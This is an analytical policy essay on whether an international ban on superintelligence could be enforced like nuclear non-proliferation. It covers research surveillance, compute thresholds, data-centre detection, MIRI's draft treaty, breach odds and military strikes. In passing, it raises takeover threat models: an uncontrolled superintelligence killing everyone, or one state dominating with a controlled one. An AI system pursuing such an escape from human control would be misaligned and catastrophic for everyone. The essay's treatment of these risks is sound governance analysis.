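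To enforce limits on research, inspectors would have to watch people. Each country would set up an agency to keep in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, explain the limits and punish anyone who crossed them. American and Chinese officials could interview people who had worked on restricted topics, perhaps with someone from the researcher's own government present. They could also track where these people worked and place auditors inside organisations whose projects were hard to tell from banned ones.

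Scher and colleagues suggest in a footnote that governments might explore treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity. Baruch raised a similar idea for atomic energy in 1946, but the NPT did not include it.

A less personal check would be to inspect the code used in training runs. Runs above 10²² FLOP would be allowed to use only methods on an approved list, so an unfamiliar method in the code would suggest that someone had done banned research, much as uranium particles on an inspector's wipe can suggest undeclared nuclear work.

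In an urgent case, the head of the technical body could also redefine restricted research immediately. The change would last thirty days, or longer if the United States and China agreed. By contrast, a change to the IAEA's safeguards list binds only the states that accept it.

Scher and colleagues cite the American "born secret" rule as a precedent. But readers of *The Progressive*'s article on the hydrogen bomb would still have needed fissile material, whereas anyone with enough chips could use a better training method as soon as they read about it. So the enforcers of an AI ban would have a stronger reason to suppress publication. The IAEA's Additional Protocol avoids this conflict between enforcement and publication by excluding basic science.

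AI research also involves far more people than bomb design. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the leading AI companies at about 5,000, of whom a few hundred may be critical. Governments could plausibly keep track of that many, and the Los Alamos laboratory alone employs more. But the main AI conferences draw about 70,000 people, and the most important chip companies employ around a million. Millions more, perhaps tens of millions, have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. Most bomb designers worked at fenced sites for governments that had vetted them, while AI researchers work in companies, universities and their own homes, and many are used to publishing what they find.

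Even close tracking might not be enough. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services would notice a large secret project but could miss a few people developing a new kind of AI on ordinary computers. If those people succeeded, they could badly damage the agreement, because its limits assume that dangerous systems need a lot of hardware.

Interviews also don't help when AI systems do the research. The draft, written in 2025, gave this problem little weight because the models available that summer did not seem able to contribute much. A year later, Choussat and Khoja treat AI systems that design their successors as the most dangerous path. To be sure nobody was using a permitted model for banned research, inspectors would have to know what its users were asking it to do. Many AI companies already scan conversations for attempts to make biological weapons, and an AI ban could make such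 scanning a duty they owe to foreign governments.

Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea" and accept that governments could misuse parts of their plan. They argue that without a ban, one to ten people might control superintelligence, which would be a far greater threat to freedom. If they are right, the restrictions may be justified, but they would still do just as much harm. They hope to limit abuse through narrow legal powers, openness and control by several countries, though legal limits did not protect Klaus Traube from West German agents.

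### A technology with no clean line

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn reject the nuclear comparison in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They doubt that governments can control chips for long, and they argue that AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than nuclear weapons. AI has uses across the economy, whereas nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy.

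Horowitz and Kahn add that the military value of AI rises gradually. A country either has a nuclear weapon or it doesn't, and even a crude weapon changes how other countries treat its owner. One AI model is only somewhat better than another, so there is no natural line between permitted and forbidden models. They concede that superintelligence might one day create such a line, but they consider this unproven. They prefer standards for particular uses, like those that regulators set for medicines and civil aviation.

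Supporters of a ban can accept most of this and reply that they would forbid only the largest training runs. Baker and colleagues, for instance, consider only work that uses thousands of high-end chips for months. A bank's fraud detector needs far less. Under a ban, the bank would have to wait for better general-purpose models, but nobody would need to inspect it. The limit would be somewhat arbitrary, but inspectors would at least have a number they could try to check.

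This reply is weaker if the limit is low, and the proposed limits differ by a factor of a thousand. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that the strictest, MIRI's, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, while two others would set the limit at 10²⁷. MIRI's draft would also regulate any group of chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s, while the other two would start at roughly 100 or 1,000. Koopmanschap and Barten also describe what sites of different sizes look like and cite a 2023 estimate of the number of data centres.

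| Chips at the site | Power | What shows from outside | Data centres this size or larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for such a small building | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 H100s | 1 MW | Chillers like those of a hospital or supermarket | Somewhere between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 H100s | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 10,000 to 30,000 |
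| 16 H100s | About 16 kW | Nothing, since two servers fit in a cabinet | No estimate |

The counts include data centres that do no AI work, and they probably miss some that do. Even so, an inspectorate that covered only the largest sites might have about as many to visit as the IAEA, which visited some 1,380 in 2024. If the limit were 100 chips, it would have tens of thousands, and if the limit were 16, it would have to inspect university departments and small companies.

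Smaller hidden sites are also much harder to find. In one test, a program that looked for data centres in satellite images found every one above 10 MW and missed all four below it. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that their figure of 10,000 chips rests on this single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better. But a government that tried hard might be able to hide a site with 10,000 chips, or possibly even 100,000. Smaller sites would not make checking known sites or tracking new chips harder in the same way.

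When investigators can't identify a data centre from the outside, they have to rely more on informants, sales records and people's job histories. The limit on computing power would have to fall over time if training methods kept improving, so a ban that at first covered a few hundred giant data centres could eventually extend to offices and homes. Restricting research, as MIRI proposes, would slow that fall but put researchers under surveillance from the start. A ban of a few years on only the very largest training runs might avoid both problems, but MIRI wants one that could last for decades.

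## Who would enforce an AI ban, and how much cheating it could tolerate

If an inspector found a banned training run, somebody would have to act on the finding. Under the nuclear ban, the IAEA only reports what it finds, and governments decide whether to punish. Several proposals would also leave enforcement of an AI ban to governments, so that no world authority could give orders to everyone. Enforcement of the nuclear ban stayed fairly mild partly because that ban could survive a few failures, whereas a single failure might end an AI ban.

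### Licences at home, chips from abroad

Belfield's plan begins with national regulators. A company would have to tell its own government before starting a very large training run, and might eventually need permission. If it refused to cooperate, the government could stop it from stockpiling advanced chips. Training at this scale costs so much that Belfield expects regulators to deal with only five to ten companies.

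An international agency would set common standards and might eventually audit the largest data centres. Belfield contrasts this with an earlier proposal by Trager and colleagues for a body that would certify whole countries, much as international aviation and shipping bodies do. Under either plan, governments would still license and punish companies.

The Secure Chips Agreement would give countries a reason to comply. Its members would not export large quantities of the best AI chips to any country that had failed the agency's checks, much as Article III of the NPT makes safeguards a condition of nuclear trade. A country that returned to compliance could start buying again. The threat should work fairly quickly, because stockpiled chips go out of date within a few years. At first only the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would need to take an active part. The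 controls would cover fewer than one in 400,000 of the world's chips, so hardly anyone else would notice them.

This arrangement divides power between the agency, which could find a country in breach, and the exporters, which could withhold chips. Withholding chips would give the exporters no authority over the country's courts or newspapers. The exporters could also disagree with one another, as the members of the Security Council do.

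One of Belfield's later steps would concentrate power more. Chips could be designed to slow down or stop unless an electronic certificate was regularly renewed. Whoever issued the certificates could switch off computers in another country, a power the IAEA has never had over reactors.

The bigger problem is that Belfield wants to regulate advanced AI, not ban it. Withholding chips pressures countries that have to import them, but a ban would require the United States, which already has most of the world's AI chips, to stop its own companies. Belfield also expects the agency to start without China, because of espionage fears and the dispute over American export controls.

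### Two governments with nobody above them

The NPT avoided this problem by letting its five strongest members keep their weapons. An AI ban that exempted the leaders would achieve very little. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped and nobody else did, the next developer might catch up in a couple of years.

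MIRI's draft agreement would therefore bind both the United States and China and put them in charge of everyone else. The two countries would be the first members of an Executive Council that would supervise the inspectors and set policy.

| | Nuclear regime | MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who supervises the inspectors | A board of 35 governments, usually by majority vote | The United States and China, each with a veto |
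| Changing the treaty | An amendment binds only the states that ratify it | The Council can amend the agreement without other members' consent |
| Leaving | Three months' notice | Twelve months' notice, and the state must give up or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making machines |
| Use of force | The NPT has no provision for it | Any member may use it as a last resort |

The two vetoes would stop either government from using the agreement to rule alone, but they would also protect each from being caught cheating. Both countries would have inspectors at their declared data centres, but a search of a suspected secret site would need the Council's unanimous approval. China could therefore block a search in China, and the United States could block one in Nevada. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the draft cites as its model, a search goes ahead unless a large majority votes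 to stop it.

Each government would therefore depend heavily on its own spies. MIRI's draft allows for this by forbidding members to interfere with one another's satellites and other lawful means of surveillance. American intelligence caused a scandal when it used UNSCOM's work in Iraq for its own purposes, but the draft would routinely give Washington and Beijing its inspectors' findings.

Other countries would have much less protection. Members outside the Council could suggest amendments, but the Council could ignore them. A country that left would lose every cluster larger than 16 H100s, and other states could still attack it if they had credible evidence that it was working towards superintelligence. The draft's defence is that no agreement will work without the two leading powers, and that the Council could admit more members. This is probably true, but for a country such as Brazil,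 the result would be closer to a joint dictatorship over one technology than to the nuclear regime, where rivals on the Board and the Security Council often block each other.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Neither government is close to accepting such limits. In Washington in late September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and open a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces the two official statements. They differ mainly in that the American one calls AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it. The dialogue commits them only to "exchange views on risks and benefits".

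*Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reports that the summit produced no binding agreement on AI. Trump intended to leave regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is", while Xi wanted the technology to stay "under human control". The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) reports that China's government spoke warmly of the talks.

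On 10 November Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said that the United States and China would keep competing but would share methods for testing models (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Their dialogue includes no commitment to slow development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). A week later it was still unclear who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

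Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had discussed superintelligence but not how to define it. Just before the meeting, the United States had tightened limits on selling advanced AI chips to China.

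MIRI's plan for reaching a ban in stages also starts with building confidence, so these talks could be a first step toward one. But Washington is still using its hold on the chip supply to stay ahead of China. Under a ban, it would have to use that hold to stop American companies too.

### Why none is harder than a few

The reward for cheating on an arms limit grows as the permitted number approaches zero. The New START treaty let the United States and Russia deploy 1,550 long-range warheads each. If one of them had secretly deployed 300 more, it would have gained little, because the other could still have destroyed it. Under a limit of zero, 300 hidden warheads might have let one country dictate to the other.

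An AI ban would have to stop anyone from building even one superintelligence. North Korea's bombs protect it from invasion but give it little power over countries that have their own. A country that had the only superintelligence, and could control it, might have no rival able to resist it. If the country couldn't control it, MIRI expects the superintelligence to kill everyone. In either case, other governments could not adjust to one failure of the ban as they adjusted to Pakistan getting nuclear weapons.

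The nuclear record gives a rough idea of how demanding this is. Since the NPT came into force in 1970, four more countries have built their first bomb: India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea. That is one every 14 years. Only North Korea had joined the treaty first, so counting members alone gives one in 56 years. If breaches come at random at a steady average rate, then:

*chance of no breach in t years = e^(−t ÷ average years between breaches)*

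| Length of ban | Chance of no breach, at one every 14 years | Chance of no breach, at one every 56 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 70% | 91% |
| 10 years | 49% | 84% |
| 30 years | 12% | 59% |

The first rate is more relevant because a superintelligence built by a country outside the ban would be just as dangerous. An AI ban might do better or worse than the NPT. But if one breach were fatal, a ban with the NPT's record would probably fail within a generation, even though that record counts as a success for nuclear weapons.

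Supporters can reply that a ban need not last for a generation, only long enough for researchers to learn how to make advanced AI safe. Even at the worse nuclear rate, a five-year ban would probably hold. The great powers would also share an interest in stopping everyone else, even if they hoped to break the ban themselves. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a ban is pointless unless it is permanent, but it suits a short pause better than MIRI's proposal. Scher and colleagues accept that five years might reduce the risk substantially, but they want an agreement that could last for decades in case the research takes that long.

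The limits also leave some margin for cheating. DeepSeek-R1, which people have been using since January 2025, took more training compute than MIRI's draft would allow. A company that secretly trained a similar model would break the agreement but pose little danger, and other governments could safely respond with a fine or an extra inspection. A low limit therefore allows some of the tolerance that kept nuclear enforcement mild. The margin for cheating would shrink as training methods improved.

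### Force against a state that refuses

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argued for a ban in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On the book's website, *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?* argues that no leader who understood the danger would want to, and that even reckless governments would sign because building superintelligence would be suicide. If a government pressed ahead anyway, it says, "the use of military force by signatory nations may be required". It argues that saving humanity would justify limited strikes, and even a war if the other country chose to escalate.

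Force becomes necessary only when governments disagree about the danger. A leader who thinks superintelligence has a 5% chance of killing everyone and a 95% chance of making the country rich may well suspect that the coalition wants the riches for itself. Clear warnings might still deter that leader, as the website suggests, but they would also give the leader a reason to hide the project or protect it with nuclear weapons.

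Article XII of MIRI's draft would let any member take "Protective Actions" if it has "credible evidence" that a state or anyone else is working towards superintelligence in breach of the limits. These actions include sabotaging computers, seizing chips and bombing data centres. Except in an emergency, members should first try sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. The other members promise not to retaliate. The Council reviews the attack only afterwards, and can call for sanctions on the attacker if it finds the attack excessive.

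Scher and colleagues would require the attacker to publish its reasons and the conditions for stopping, limit harm to civilians, and end the attack once the threat was gone. The attacker could not use the article as a pretext for changing a government or taking territory. They argue that states will defend themselves whatever a treaty says, so it is better for the treaty to set explicit rules than to omit them.

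That is reasonable on its own, but another clause makes the rules on attacks looser than they look. The draft assumes that any unauthorised AI development over its limits is aimed at superintelligence. Secretly training a copy of DeepSeek-R1 would count, and an attacker would need to prove only that the training was happening, not that it was dangerous.

The draft's own precedents are also discouraging. One is the 1998 bombing of Iraq, in which few of the targets were weapons sites. Another is the American strike on Iran in June 2025, which the book's website also cites. That strike destroyed equipment but left the enforcers knowing less than before.

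Nuclear enforcers have often decided against force, as the United States did over North Korea in 1994, because a war looked worse than one more country with a bomb. Enforcers who believed that one failure meant extinction would weigh the risks differently. Suppose a strike would start a war that killed a million people but would remove a risk of human extinction. With eight billion people alive, the strike would save lives on average if that risk was above one in 8,000. No intelligence service can tell one chance in 8,000 from none, so almost any suspicion could seem to justify an attack. Judge Warren reasoned in much the same way when he blocked *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb.

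Governments would also have less time to find out whether a country was cheating. More than twenty years passed between the discovery of Iran's hidden plants and the first air strikes on them, and governments spent many of those years negotiating. MIRI's draft gives an accused government 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. Scher and colleagues hope this is quick enough that other states will wait for the answer. They considered destroying the world's AI chips, which would be safer because a country that wanted to cheat might then need a decade or more to rebuild the industry, but decided against it because the chips are so useful. Destroying them would have let other states be more patient with people and governments suspected of cheating.

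Another limit on force is that nobody can safely use it against a nuclear power. China and the United States will not bomb each other's data centres to enforce a treaty. They would have to comply because they feared AI themselves and knew that if one resumed the race, the other would too. Scher and colleagues also mention the possibility of a switch that would let each country permanently disable the other's chips. Air strikes would be an option only against weaker countries, as they have been in the nuclear regime.

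### Policing people who stand to gain

Nuclear weapons earn their owners no money. Khan's network profited from selling the technology, but its only customers were a few governments. A better AI model could make a fortune for almost any company that owned it, so an AI ban would have opponents inside every country that enforced it, including shareholders and smugglers. Anyone who cheated would have to hide their model, which would make it harder to sell, but they could still use it secretly, for example to trade shares or design products.

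As long as training needs big data centres, governments can enforce most of a ban by regulating a few large companies. Even then they would need strong powers. Scher and colleagues suggest that the US government could move chips into monitored buildings by using eminent domain, its constitutional power to take private property for public use in return for compensation. It could stop engineers from explaining restricted methods to foreign colleagues, because American law already treats some such conversations as exports. A 1951 law also lets it forbid inventors to publish or even use their own inventions, and it has issued hundreds of these orders on cryptography.

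Governments could use money as well as threats. From 1994 an international centre paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful research so that they would not sell their skills abroad. A similar scheme for AI researchers would probably cost little compared with the value of the industry, and it would be much gentler than tracking their jobs.

Enforcing the ban through states would give each government a new reason to watch its own people. Article XII applies to private groups as well as states. If a few researchers in Lagos broke the limits without the Nigerian government's knowledge, another member could sabotage or bomb their computers in the middle of the city. Governments would therefore want to find such people before foreign intelligence services did, and they would have little reason to worry about watching too many people.

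How far enforcement went would depend mostly on the country. The draft requires countries to set penalties that deter research violations and are proportionate to them, but it leaves trials to national law. A researcher whom the police wrongly suspected would have to rely on local courts. In the United States, that researcher could sue and might win. In China, the state already watches its citizens closely, and an agreement that the United States had asked for would give it another justification for doing so.

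Even without creating a world ruler, an AI ban could therefore give many governments general political control over their own people. The nuclear rules offer little help with this, because INFCIRC/153 limits the IAEA's inspectors but not the national police. An AI agreement with the same limits would stop foreign inspectors from reading a researcher's private email but leave the researcher's own government free to do so.
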